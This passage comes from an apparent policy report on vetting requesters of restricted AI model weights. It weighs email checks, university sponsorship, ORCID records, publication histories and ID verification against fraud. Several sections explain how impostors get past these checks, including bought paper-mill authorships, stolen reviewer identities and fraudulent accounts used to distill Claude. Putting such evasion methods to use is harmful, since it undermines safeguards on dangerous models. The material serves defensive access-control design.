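In June 2025 the Department of Education started requiring identity checks for some first-time applicants for aid. It says it found almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week and prevented more than $1 billion in fraud during the year, but it did not explain how it calculated that total. Echelman (2026) reported in *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* that California officials also believed the fraud was slowing, partly because of new systems for verifying identity. If they are right, this suggests that colleges had to add an identity check before their enrolment records, and the email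 addresses based on them, became more trustworthy.

The extra checking takes staff time. ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* (January 2026) described admissions staff in San Jose as stretched thin. Fraudsters also adapt. After Lane tightened its checks, they changed their approach by the following summer.

### Student discounts and AI accounts

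Companies that offer student discounts face smaller frauds by more people. Some graduates use their old student email addresses, and other people submit forged documents. Verification firms rarely publish how many forgeries they catch, but their product updates show what worries them.

In 2025, SheerID improved its detection of forged documents, including those that reuse the same template, and began using more of the affiliation data that universities send at login (SheerID, 2025). In early 2026 it began checking for reused forgeries every hour, a process that had previously taken up to 24 hours. By spring it had added background screening for automated traffic and given retailers the option to send discount codes only by email, so that scripts could not collect them from a web page (SheerID, 2026). It also introduced a feature for campus events that automatically approves students based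 on their institution, email domain and the time of the event. A retailer can reasonably accept some extra fraud to gain more customers.

The company's clients can keep personal information for at most 730 days. That is long enough for a discount, but a leak of weights could be discovered later, so a gatekeeper using such a service would need to keep its own records of whom it approved.

There are few public figures on the theft and resale of genuine university accounts, or on abuse of the free credits cloud companies give students and researchers. The closest evidence comes from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The laboratories allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges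 to train their own systems.

Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes "most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". It did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each route, so the number of fake academics among them is unknown. Still, the case shows that special access for researchers can attract organisations with far more money and patience than a student seeking discounted software.

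### What the fraud figures mean for model weights

A gatekeeper offering weights for research has no reason to expect the same rates of fraud. Lassen's 65.3 per cent fraud rate reflects the money available to anyone who enrols, and most people who want a discount or a grant have little use for a large model that needs expensive hardware.

These detection methods only partly apply to requests for model weights. Lane noticed its ghost students because hundreds of applications resembled one another, and SheerID looks for forgeries that share a template. Someone who wants a single copy of the weights can submit one careful application, which gives the gatekeeper nothing to compare it with. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through their traffic and the technical details of their requests, and it could see what they were asking Claude to do, but a gatekeeper can see none of this after the weights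 are downloaded.

The finding that criminals can obtain real academic accounts, sometimes a thousand at a time, does apply to requests for model weights. An attacker needs only one account, so email checks are weak protection against organised fraudsters and states.

Email and affiliation checks can still be useful for a model as popular as the first LLaMA, because many people who are just curious will give up if they have to find a university account. If a check removes most of them with little effort, reviewers can spend more time on the remaining applicants. However, passing the check doesn't confirm that an applicant is a researcher.

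Federated login can help the gatekeeper deal with ghost students because it can distinguish student accounts from staff accounts. An invented student normally receives a student account, and a fraudster would find it harder to get onto a university's payroll. But a rule that admitted only staff would also exclude many doctoral students, who do a large share of research. Under a better rule, the gatekeeper would not approve staff or students for a high-risk model on the login alone, and would independently contact each student's supervisor for confirmation.

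### Cost per applicant

Published prices for academic affiliation checks are hard to find, so the figures here are estimates. An automated email check should cost well under a cent per applicant, because it is only a database lookup and a message. A federated login costs about the same per use, but the gatekeeper must also pay someone to connect its site to a federation and maintain the connection. If that work cost $10,000 and 5,000 people applied, it would add $2 per applicant.

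Human review costs more, and how much more depends mainly on how familiar the institution is. At $40 an hour for staff time, five minutes spent finding a requester on a university's staff page costs about $3.30. Half an hour spent on an unfamiliar institute, including messaging someone who works there, costs $20.

A gatekeeper can combine software checks with human review. If software clears 80 per cent of applicants and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the rest, the average cost is about $2 per applicant, plus setup. This saves money by letting most people through without human review, which may be acceptable for a low-risk model but is hard to justify for one whose leak would do serious harm.

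Automation also shifts the burden onto people from less familiar institutions. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project wanted a person to evaluate what applicants submit. A reviewer can accept a good explanation from an applicant at a new institute in a country without a federation, but software that looks only for a known domain will reject that applicant.

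## Sponsorship by a university's signing official

A gatekeeper can require the university to join a researcher's request through a signing official. The official is usually someone in the office that handles research grants, and their signature binds the university to an agreement. This shows the gatekeeper whether the university knows what the researcher is asking for, which a university login doesn't.

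The best-documented example comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which holds genetic and health data from research volunteers in a database called dbGaP. Once approved researchers download copies, NIH can't see how they use the data, much as a gatekeeper can't see how researchers use weights it has released. A leak of the NIH data would mainly harm the volunteers' privacy, whereas leaked weights could help someone attack other people.

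### What the signature commits the university to

NIH makes the university a party to its agreement with the researcher. The university certifies that the project description is truthful and that the researcher can do independent research and is in good standing, meaning no known sanctions by the university, funders or regulators. The official also assures NIH that the request complies with the law and the university's policies, including any requirement for ethics approval.

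Other duties begin after approval. The university must report a breach to NIH within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed account within three business days of that report. It may not share the data with anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written approval. When the project ends, it must destroy its copies, except encrypted ones it needs for its records or to support published findings.

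Under NIH's agreement, the university does not promise to pay for harm. No party indemnifies another, and each bears the losses it incurs through its own activities. NIH can, however, cut off a university that breaks the terms.

### One request to NIH

To request data from dbGaP, a researcher must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can't apply, but they can use the data under someone who can. Anyone who copied this rule for model weights would approve one person but give access to a whole laboratory, including people whose names they might never learn.

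The researcher logs in through NIH's grants system, where her university has registered her as a principal investigator. She chooses datasets, describes her project in no more than 2,000 characters, and names a senior IT official who can vouch for the university's computer security. She then picks a signing official from the list her university has registered.

That list makes it hard to invent an official. NIH also requires the official to use an organisational email address, and it rejects requests in which researchers name themselves as the official. FaceBase, a repository of data on the face and skull, also requires an official with an institutional email address and legal authority to bind the institution. An AI developer has no such register, so it would have to find each official through the university's website, because a name and address supplied by the requester could belong to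 an accomplice.

The system sends the request to the official, and the checks that follow vary by university. The office at the University of California San Diego will not approve a request until the researcher's computers meet a federal security standard, according to its *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*. NC State requires an application to its ethics board with a data security plan. In a 2014 survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 13 of 80 dbGaP users reported a full ethics review and 30 an expedited one, while 28 said their institution had waived the review or did not require it. Some of this variation may arise because only some datasets need ethics approval. Still, a gatekeeper can't assume that officials at two universities did the same checks before signing.

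After the official signs, a committee of federal employees reviews the request, mainly to check that the project fits what the volunteers consented to. If the committee approves, the researcher can download the data and use it for a year.

To continue after that, she must report on her progress and the official must sign again. NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data* warns that her account will be suspended if she hasn't renewed or closed the project within 42 days after it expires. If she moves to another university, she must close the project and apply again from there, because NIH holds the first university's signing official and IT director "ultimately responsible" for proper use. A gatekeeper for weights could also require annual renewal to learn who has left, but it would still have to trust the university's word that the departing researcher had deleted her copy.

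### Volume and delay

NIH's committees received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78 per cent, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sponsorship can evidently work on this scale when universities already have signing officials and a shared system for reaching them.

NIH puts the average committee review at two weeks, but researchers have reported much longer waits overall. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) reports that at the University of California Santa Cruz, a straightforward application for controlled data took two to three months on average and a complicated one up to six. The university's own reviews, including one by its lawyers, accounted for some of that time. In the 2014 survey, 30 of the 80 dbGaP users received their data in under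 three months and another 30 in three to four months. These figures are old and cover the whole process, but they suggest that much of the delay comes before the committee sees the request, so a gatekeeper can't shorten that part by hiring more reviewers.

### Known violations

By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and found 38 violations, or about 0.1 per cent, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. GAO counted another 40 confirmed violations between then and May 2024.

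These numbers are low, but they don't measure how often NIH approved someone it should have refused. The first 38 include software faults and mistakes by the people who submitted the data. In ten of the later 40, a publication didn't credit the database. The more relevant cases include seven in which researchers went beyond the approved project, seven security breaches, and three in which unapproved people used the data.

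NIH also finds only some kinds of misconduct. It learned of the later violations from annual reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. GAO criticised NIH for not proactively auditing whether researchers had implemented the required security measures. A researcher who quietly gave a copy to another group could easily have escaped notice.

In one early case, NIH recalled a dataset that included data from a volunteer who had withdrawn. It asked the 49 approved users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy their copies and confirmed that they had, according to its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). A developer could ask the same of people holding its weights, but anyone who had already leaked them would have little reason to respond honestly.

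A signature does not always prove who is making the request, either. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests from these countries had raised doubts about whether they were legitimate or came from the people named in them. Until then, NIH had approved requests from these countries at about the same rate as others. It said that reviewing more than 2,500 of them a year took too much labour, so it refused them all instead of investigating each applicant further.

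### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose sponsorship as a way to control access to biological AI tools. They published the proposal in February 2026 and modelled it on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients. It has three tiers:

1. The researcher applies through an institution, which confirms who they are, checks their proposed use and vouches for them.
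2. The host (the organisation that runs the tool) screens the tool's output for sequences that resemble known pathogens or dangerous functions.
3. The host watches each user's behaviour over time for activity that doesn't fit the declared project.

In the first tier, the host keeps a list of institutions whose endorsement it trusts, which could include companies and hospitals as well as universities. The host might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding, a good compliance record or an existing relationship, and it would ask for more evidence for more dangerous tools. It would also refuse people and organisations on government sanctions lists.

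An institution could sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or independent researcher, by submitting the request, vetting the person and overseeing their work. Feldman and colleagues think few unaffiliated people have a good reason to use the most dangerous tools on their own, so they do not propose a way to get access without a sponsor.

A user who misused their access would lose it, and their sponsor's standing would suffer. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users, or ignored misconduct, could lose access for everyone there. Hosts would share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that a user banned by one host could not move to another.

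The proposal is attractive to a host with thousands of applicants because the host can vet a few hundred institutions and let them vet the individuals. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions can judge researchers better than a host can, because they already hire, train and supervise them. They support this with comparisons to banking and biosafety rules, not with a trial of the scheme.

### What the official knows about the researcher

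An official normally has little time to assess each researcher. NIH (2026) estimates that it takes 30 minutes to review and certify a new request and 18 minutes for a renewal. That is enough time to confirm that the researcher works at the university, check for known sanctions and make sure the paperwork is complete, but not to investigate the researcher's loyalties or find out whether they have another employer. NIH's committee doesn't make up for this, since it mostly reviews the project.

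A head of department has probably met the researcher, and a supervisor may have worked with them for years. But the official may sign for thousands of staff and know hardly any of them. Feldman and colleagues' claim that an institution is well placed to judge a researcher relies on knowledge that may never reach the official.

The comparison with the federal programme for dangerous pathogens has a similar weakness. In that programme, the government relies on the institution but also does its own risk assessment of each person.

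A gatekeeper could strengthen sponsorship by asking for a second signature from the requester's supervisor or head of department. That person should state that they know the requester, understand why the project needs the weights and know where the requester will store them. The official would then confirm that the university endorses the statement. This would help against an impostor and might expose a weak project, but an insider can still deceive a supervisor who has trusted them for years.

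### Whether a ban would deter a large university

The threat of a university-wide ban is weaker than it sounds, because the university can guess that the developer will hesitate to impose one. If one doctoral student leaks a model, a ban would also stop the work of perhaps hundreds of uninvolved people, whose research the developer may want. Feldman and colleagues themselves reserve the penalty for institutions that vouch badly more than once or don't deal with misconduct. That rule is fair for a tool on a server, but with weights the first leak may do most of the damage.

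NIH has been sparing with penalties too. It required remediation plans, suspended access or took similar action in eight of the 40 cases GAO counted, though nine were still under investigation in September 2024. It often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported their own mistake and quickly fixed it. This leniency encourages reporting, because a university that expected an automatic ban would have a reason not to report a leak.

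A single developer also has less power over a university than NIH does, since NIH funds much of the university's medical research. If one company banned the university, its researchers could often use another company's model or an open-weight one. If developers shared their exclusion lists, a ban would matter more, especially to a university that wanted access to future models.

The lists would also make mistakes more harmful. If a developer wrongly blames a university for a leak, every other host that uses the list might refuse the university's researchers. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, but hosts that share a list would need common rules on how much evidence justifies an entry, how long it lasts, and who can remove it.

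Punishing sponsors could also lead cautious officials to refuse independent researchers, because a university gains little by sponsoring one and could lose its standing if that person misbehaves. A refusal may only mean that no one at the university had time to vet a stranger, but Feldman and colleagues treat it as a sign that the person may be risky.

### Liability for work the university cannot see

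Feldman and colleagues write that institutions that vouch for researchers "implicitly accept responsibility for their vetting". University lawyers would probably want to know what that responsibility covers before anyone signs. NIH's experience shows that many universities will certify facts, keep data secure and report breaches under an agreement that excludes indemnity. It does not show that they would agree to pay for damage caused by a misused AI model, which could far exceed what they could insure.

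Institutions want their duties spelled out even when they deal with NIH. NIH asked for comments on a draft policy for controlled-access data (Federal Register, 2025). Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked NIH to clarify the institutions' role in managing such data. The AAU, an association of research universities, objected to undefined terms and asked, for example, whether NIH's "data lifecycle" includes early oversight by a university's ethics board.

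Under the proposal, the university judges the person, and the host monitors work that would otherwise go unseen. But two of the three tiers, output screening and behavioural monitoring, stop working once the user downloads the weights. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't control models people run locally, and they say that hosts who want to apply it must not release tools openly. They also write that "neither mechanism alone provides adequate protection", referring to identity checks and monitoring, so a gatekeeper that adopts only the first tier for restricted weights is relying on a check they considered inadequate on its own.

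They concede that even the full scheme is not a complete defence against states that set up front institutions or a malicious insider who works slowly and carefully. A front institution can appoint its own signing official, whose signature will be valid, so the host has to detect the front when deciding which institutions to trust.

If downloaded weights stay on a university's own computers, the university can see more of how they are used than the developer can. As a condition of sponsorship, a gatekeeper could require the university to keep the only copy on a managed cluster, prevent users from exporting it and log who used it. Some universities already run AlphaFold 3 on shared clusters, though Google's terms have made others wary of central copies. The developer would still need to audit these controls to avoid relying on promises, much as NIH has done.

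NIH has a stronger arrangement for its All of Us programme, which is collecting health and genetic data from at least a million people. Researchers must analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform and can't download it. GAO reports that the programme carries out random audits and that the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. The equivalent for AI models would be closer to remote white-box access than to a release of weights.

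### OpenAI's programme for life-science institutions

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* already admits institutions instead of individuals. Selected institutions can use models that answer in more detail on dual-use biology, meaning work that could help either medicine or an attacker. An institution must have an existing service agreement with OpenAI and request an application through its account representative. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and how it wants to use the models.

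This resembles the trusted list in Feldman and colleagues' proposal, but OpenAI starts with customers it already knows. A contract gives OpenAI a named contact and some history with the institution, which it would not get from a stranger's form. The requirement also excludes researchers, however well qualified, whose institutions have no agreement. In its public description, OpenAI does not explain how an institution should choose or check the people who will use the service.

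OpenAI keeps the weights and continues to monitor for abuse, and its models still refuse requests related to weapons. The programme is therefore a precedent for vetting institutions, but it offers little reassurance that giving them model weights would be safe.

### Cost and who pays it

University staff do most of the work on a request. NIH estimates that a new request takes an official half an hour and the investigator 45 minutes. At average wages, that time costs about $30 and $37, or $67 in total. A renewal costs about $30. These figures exclude staff benefits and any separate work by ethics boards, lawyers or security teams.

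NIH's own cost per request is harder to work out, because the roughly $7.5 million a year it spends on the system also covers registering and storing data, and its list of staff costs has no separate item for the committees that review requests. NIH also based its estimate on 4,430 requests a year, less than a tenth of the number GAO reported for 2023. It attributes a fall in its paperwork estimate to fewer applicants and fewer requests from each, but does not explain why its count differs from GAO's. Dividing the total by NIH's count gives about $1,700 per request, and dividing it by GAO's gives about $160, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of what vetting costs.

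For restricted weights, suppose a department head spends an hour on the second signature and the university's security staff spend two hours checking where the weights will be kept. At $60 an hour, this adds $180 to the $67, so the university pays about $250 per requester. Building a secure cluster would cost extra.

The gatekeeper might spend 15 minutes contacting the official and reading each request, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. Vetting the institution might take another ten hours, or $400. If the institution sends ten requesters, the total is $50 each. If a small institute sends only one, the total is $410, so a gatekeeper trying to save money will be tempted to limit its list to large universities.

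## Publication records and ORCID profiles

A signing official can confirm a researcher's post but seldom knows whether the researcher is any good. Publications are better evidence of that, and a gatekeeper can look them up without anyone's permission. However, anyone can copy someone else's list of papers, or now buy authorship of a paper without doing any research.

### How an ORCID record comes about

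Many researchers share a name, and some publish under several. To distinguish them, ORCID, a nonprofit run by its member institutions, gives each researcher a 16-digit identifier, the ORCID iD, linked to an online record. Anyone can register for free with a given name, an email address and a password, and ORCID holds no passport or national identity numbers. It allows each email address on only one record and points out existing accounts that might belong to the same person. This prevents accidental duplicates, but a person can still create a second record with a second email address.

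The owner of an ORCID profile can type in jobs, degrees, grants and papers. With the owner's permission, member organisations can also add entries. For example, a university can add a job, a funder can add a grant, and a publisher can add a paper. Entries added by member organisations are the "trust markers" that Northover recommends to publishers.

A gatekeeper's request form should have a button that sends the requester to ORCID's website to sign in, after which ORCID passes the requester's iD to the gatekeeper. Requesters should not type in an iD themselves, because iDs are public and they could enter anyone's. ORCID forbids typed-in iDs wherever sign-in is possible. ORCID's *Integration and API FAQ* says that signing in proves that the requester owns the iD, though more precisely it proves that the requester controls the account.

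### Who added each entry

A public ORCID page shows a green check mark beside the source of each entry that a member organisation added. Software can also read the entry's source field, which contains either the owner's own iD or the name of an organisation, and the date the entry first appeared. For a quicker check, ORCID provides a summary that counts confirmed and self-asserted entries separately.

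ORCID's example summary, for a researcher called Sofia Garcia, shows why it matters who added each entry. It lists an associate professorship, a PhD and seven works. Garcia entered the professorship, her degrees and four of the works herself. Member organisations added the other three works, and the only job that an employer confirmed ended in 2019. The confirmed entries are therefore evidence of some past research activity but not of her current post.

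DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that a work gets a check mark if DataCite adds it to ORCID automatically, but ORCID treats the same work as self-asserted if researchers import it themselves from DataCite's database. A real paper can therefore lack a check mark. An impostor could also earn one for a newly written document that nobody has reviewed, because DataCite registers identifiers for many repositories that accept uploads without peer review.

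The name in the source field can also mislead. According to *ORCID Assertion Assurance Pathways* (Haak, Demeranville and Peters, 2018), it may belong to the researcher, to a service passing on someone else's information, or to the organisation responsible for that information. To find out whether a university confirmed a job, a gatekeeper has to check that the source is the university or a system acting for it.

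ORCID also treats a verified institutional email domain as a trust marker, and about 2.9 million active records had one when it introduced the feature. Researchers can show the domain without revealing their full email address, which under 5 per cent of them make public. But a verified domain is no stronger evidence than the gatekeeper's own email check, and it has the same weaknesses.

### What ORCID does not verify

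ORCID (2022) says it has no way to prevent fake profiles. Its terms of use require people to describe themselves accurately, and anyone can dispute false information. ORCID then investigates and, if necessary, locks the record until the owner corrects it. ORCID also uses software to look for obvious spam. Beyond that, it expects readers to judge a record by its trust markers.

At the same webinar, ORCID said it would claim only "IAL1", the lowest level in the identity standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At the time, IAL1 required no proof that a user was a particular real person.

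ORCID's member organisations commit to adding accurate information. But ORCID describes its membership as open to all, so a front institution could presumably join and confirm the jobs of its staff. A gatekeeper therefore has to judge the organisation that added a trust marker as well as the researcher.

### What a publication record proves

A genuine publication record in the right field is good evidence that the requester could do research when the papers appeared. Someone who has published several interpretability studies probably knows how to work with model weights. The evidence is weaker if the requester is one of thirty authors, since the others may have done all the work relevant to the proposed project.

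Publications are weak evidence of where a person works today, because papers keep the old affiliation after the author moves. They also don't show intent, and a respected scientist with an undeclared second employer would still have an excellent publication record.

The gatekeeper also has to check that the requester wrote the papers. Having the requester sign in through ORCID helps if publishers added the papers to that record. Otherwise, the gatekeeper can email the address printed on a recent paper and ask the author to confirm the request. This takes little effort and can expose someone impersonating a real scientist, although the address may no longer work.

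PhysioNet, a repository of medical data at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses ORCID to decide who may access sensitive hospital records. In 2022 it received more than 50 applications a day, and an administrator reviewed each one. PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) says reviewers look for information that publishers and employers have added to an applicant's ORCID profile. Applicants must also name a reference, such as a supervisor. The reference is especially useful when applicants have typed in every profile entry themselves, since the supervisor may already be in PhysioNet's system with a better record. PhysioNet's staff told an ORCID webinar that trust markers had made reviews much more efficient, but they gave no measurements and did not say how many false applicants they had caught.

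### Papers for sale

Paper mills make it possible to have a genuine publication record without genuine research. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) provides the best evidence on their scale, combining several expert-compiled lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. The number of suspected articles had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubled every 15. Better detection may account for some of this growth, but according to the paper, experts generally agree that most paper-mill articles remain undetected.

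Richardson and colleagues also examined how these papers get past peer review. The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, so they could test whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more problematic papers than chance would explain. They flagged 45 editors (0.25 per cent), partly for the papers they accepted and partly for sending their own papers to other flagged editors. These 45 had handled 1.3 per cent of the journal's articles but 30.2 per cent of those it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. A published paper may therefore not give a gatekeeper independent evidence about a researcher, because the editor who accepted it may have taken part in the fraud.

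A list of approved journals offers limited protection. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, a business that says it can guarantee publication in certain journals and has named 188 of them on its website since 2018. More than half were in Scopus, a large commercial index of research. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020 (33 per cent), compared with 0.5 per cent of its active journals overall. In May 2021 ARDA replaced a group of the dropped journals on its website with new ones, so a gatekeeper's list would always be somewhat out of date.

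Checking for retractions also misses many suspect papers. Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 articles that shared duplicated images, a strong sign that the studies did not happen as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1 per cent of them. Reading the papers can reveal problems that databases miss. For example, one journal that ARDA listed covered HIV/AIDS care but had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

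Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine, and the rates may differ in AI. But the same study also examined conferences run by IEEE, the engineering society, and found 183 with unusually many papers containing "tortured phrases", which are odd substitutes for standard terms and often a sign of disguised copying. AI researchers usually publish in conferences, so a gatekeeper should not assume that conference papers are more trustworthy than journal articles.

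### What a buyer gets

Paper mills' customers do not have to know any science. According to *How to fight fake papers*, mills advertise papers online, sell places in the author list and handle the whole publication process. The price depends on the buyer's position in the list and the standing of the journal. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, adds that first and last places cost the most and that the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. An impostor might pay more for an accepted paper to shorten the wait. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the number of such agencies at more than 1,000.

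Language models have made fake papers cheaper to produce. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes mills that take public data, run standard analyses and have a model write the text around the results. It is an opinion piece, and its figure of hundreds of thousands of fake publications a year is an estimate repeated from elsewhere. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to Richardson and colleagues, that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review stays expensive.

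An impostor may be able to write a paper with a capable AI model instead of buying one from a paper mill, although the paper still has to pass peer review somewhere. A short record in minor journals is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it used to be. If the requested model is dangerous, the gatekeeper could use a twenty-minute call to ask the requester to explain one of their own papers. Someone who bought authorship may struggle to explain the choice of a particular method.

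### Fake reviewers with real publications

Instead of buying papers, impostors can also claim somebody else's. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened on OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that manages peer review for most of the leading AI conferences. OpenReview staff investigated between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 profiles with false identities.

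The dishonest researcher usually wanted to review their own work. They signed up as a reviewer using another scientist's name, affiliation and publications, but gave an email address they controlled. The conference organisers accepted them because they appeared well qualified. The researcher then expressed interest in reviewing their own paper, or adjusted the false profile so that the matching software paired them with it, and wrote a favourable review.

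All 94 profiles had an email address that OpenReview had verified by sending a link. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, and the other two used the ".edu" domains of institutions that had closed. In many cases, the university let members and visitors create email aliases, and the impostor chose one resembling the name of a real person there. These people would have passed both an email check and a publication check, because neither shows that the person wrote the papers.

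These are only the cases OpenReview found, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of reviewers are fake. They are still more relevant to requests for model weights than most evidence on academic fraud, because the impostors came from AI research and knew what a convincing profile looks like.

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same email address or account, or requiring the reviewer to sign in with the ORCID iD attached to those papers. They also advise looking closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline. Someone vetting requests for model weights could likewise look closely at a profile created the week before a request.

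Journals have a similar problem with reviewers whom authors suggest. *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes* warns that some may be paper-mill members using fictitious email addresses. Publishers can add completed peer reviews to ORCID records, so a fake reviewer who fooled a publisher could have a confirmed entry for a fraudulent review.

### Scoring a record

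A gatekeeper with many requests could have software score each ORCID record and send the low scores to a person. The following rule is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real applicants:

- An entry counts only if a university, a funder or a peer-reviewed journal or conference confirmed it. Email domains, peer reviews and unreviewed uploads score nothing.
- The entry earns one point for each full year since it appeared on the record, up to three points.
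- No more than two entries count from the same university, funder or publisher.
- A requester who signs in and has at least 10 points passes.

The rule uses the date an entry appeared on the record because a new record can contain old papers. A postdoctoral researcher might score as follows.

| Entry | Added by | Years on the record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | First university | 4 | 3 |
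| Current post | Second university | 1 | 1 |
| Fellowship | Funder | 2 | 2 |
| Journal article | First publisher | 5 | 3 |
| Conference paper | Second publisher | 2 | 2 |
| Three other papers | The researcher | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **11** |

She passes narrowly. Someone who opened a record last month and filled it with a famous professor's papers would score nothing, because every entry would be self-asserted. The rule is most useful against this kind of impostor, who has spent no money and only an evening on the application.

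A more patient impostor could buy authorship on papers and wait for the points to build up. The costs below assume a price of $1,000 per authorship, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Wait after the papers appear | Papers to buy | Publishers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 2 years | 5 | 3 | $5,000 |
| 3 years | 4 | 2 | $4,000 |

The wait starts only when the publisher adds the paper to the record, so if the paper still has to be reviewed, that would add months. Most lone impostors would give up, but a state would not. An organised group could prepare twenty records at once and keep them until needed. It could also skip the wait by stealing or buying an account a real researcher had built up over years.

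The gatekeeper could make fraud harder by requiring applicants to have a current job that a university has confirmed on ORCID. Bought papers would not satisfy this rule, so an impostor would need a real post or an accomplice. But the rule would also exclude genuine staff at universities that do not add jobs to ORCID, and SCImago Labs found that this practice varies between regions and sectors.

### Good researchers with poor records

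A low score should lead to further questions rather than a refusal. ORCID says that an empty summary does not indicate a problem and that a publisher may need to take other steps to get to know the author.

Doctoral students are the largest group likely to score badly. A second-year student may understand the model better than anyone else in her laboratory, yet have only one paper, still under review. Even if her university had confirmed her place on the first day, that entry would earn only one point, so she could not pass under the example rule. The gatekeeper would do better to check the record of the supervisor who confirms her project.

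When a requester has a common name, a gatekeeper who searches for papers by name may credit them with several people's work, or suspect a genuine author because the results look inconsistent. An ORCID iD solves this only where publishers have attached it to the papers. Richardson and colleagues could not obtain iDs for 91.2 per cent of the named authors in PLOS ONE. Their sample included articles from as early as 2006, several years before ORCID began, so the share is probably lower for recent papers. But many established scientists still could not use an ORCID sign-in to prove they wrote their older papers.

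Industrial scientists may stop publishing when they join a company, because their employer keeps the results secret. Their record then shows a promising start followed by years without papers. A reviewer could instead accept patents, a technical talk or a public code repository, or ask the applicant to describe their experience in a call. These take longer to judge than a list of papers, and a code repository needs the same proof that it belongs to the applicant.

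### Time and cost

These figures are estimates because published accounts of ORCID checks do not give a cost per applicant. An automated check costs almost nothing to run once built. ORCID's public data service is free for non-commercial use, but only members can retrieve the record summary through software, and an AI company would probably need membership. If setting up the sign-in and scoring cost as much as connecting to a federation in the earlier example, it would add the same $2 per applicant, before any membership fee.

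A manual check might take five minutes to see who added the entries and ten to read two abstracts and look for retractions. At $40 an hour, those 15 minutes would cost $10. A twenty-minute call about one of the papers would add about $13, plus the time to arrange it. At PhysioNet's rate of 50 applications a day, the manual checks alone would take 12.5 hours of staff time and cost $500 daily.

If software cleared 60 per cent of applicants and a reviewer checked the rest, the average cost would be $6 per applicant. But the reviewer would see mostly students and industrial scientists, while the software would clear a fraudster who had bought four papers and waited three years. For a high-risk model, the gatekeeper should have someone read every applicant's papers, which raises the average to $12.

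## Commercial identity verification

A requester can answer an email, sign in to ORCID and list ten confirmed papers without anyone seeing their face. A commercial identity verification company, such as Persona, asks the requester for a photograph of a government identity document and a live picture of their face. It checks that the document looks genuine and that the faces match, then reports the result to the gatekeeper.

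The main US standard for identity verification is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines cover identity proofing, which means establishing that someone is a particular real person, but not whether that person is suitable for a service. The gatekeeper still has to decide that.

### How a check works

The requester begins by photographing an identity document. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI, for example, accepts documents including passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits. The document must be an unexpired original that shows a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and photocopies, presumably because a copy can hide signs of tampering.

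The verification company then examines the document. Under the NIST guidelines, it must confirm that the document has the right format, security features and accurate details, and shows no signs of forgery or alteration. Software or trained staff can do this from an image.

Checking a digital signature is a stronger test. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing government has signed, and a company can read the chip through the requester's phone. A forger may imitate a hologram well enough to pass in a photograph, but can't produce the signature without the government's secret key. OpenAI doesn't accept mobile driving licences, which NIST counts as digital evidence, so it seems to rely mainly on photographs.

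Next, software compares the portrait on the document with a new picture of the requester and scores their similarity. The company chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A higher minimum stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine people whose passport photographs are old. A separate liveness test checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the requester to turn their head. Without it, an impostor could hold up a photograph of the document's owner.

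The company also compares the requester's details with outside records. NIST prefers the issuer's own records, such as a state driver-licensing agency's, but accepts other regulated sources whose information comes from an issuer. It requires a search of death records and recommends looking for other warning signs, such as a phone number recently moved to a new device or many applications from one computer. A US company may find it much harder to consult another country's records, so its check of a foreign requester may be little more than a photograph comparison.

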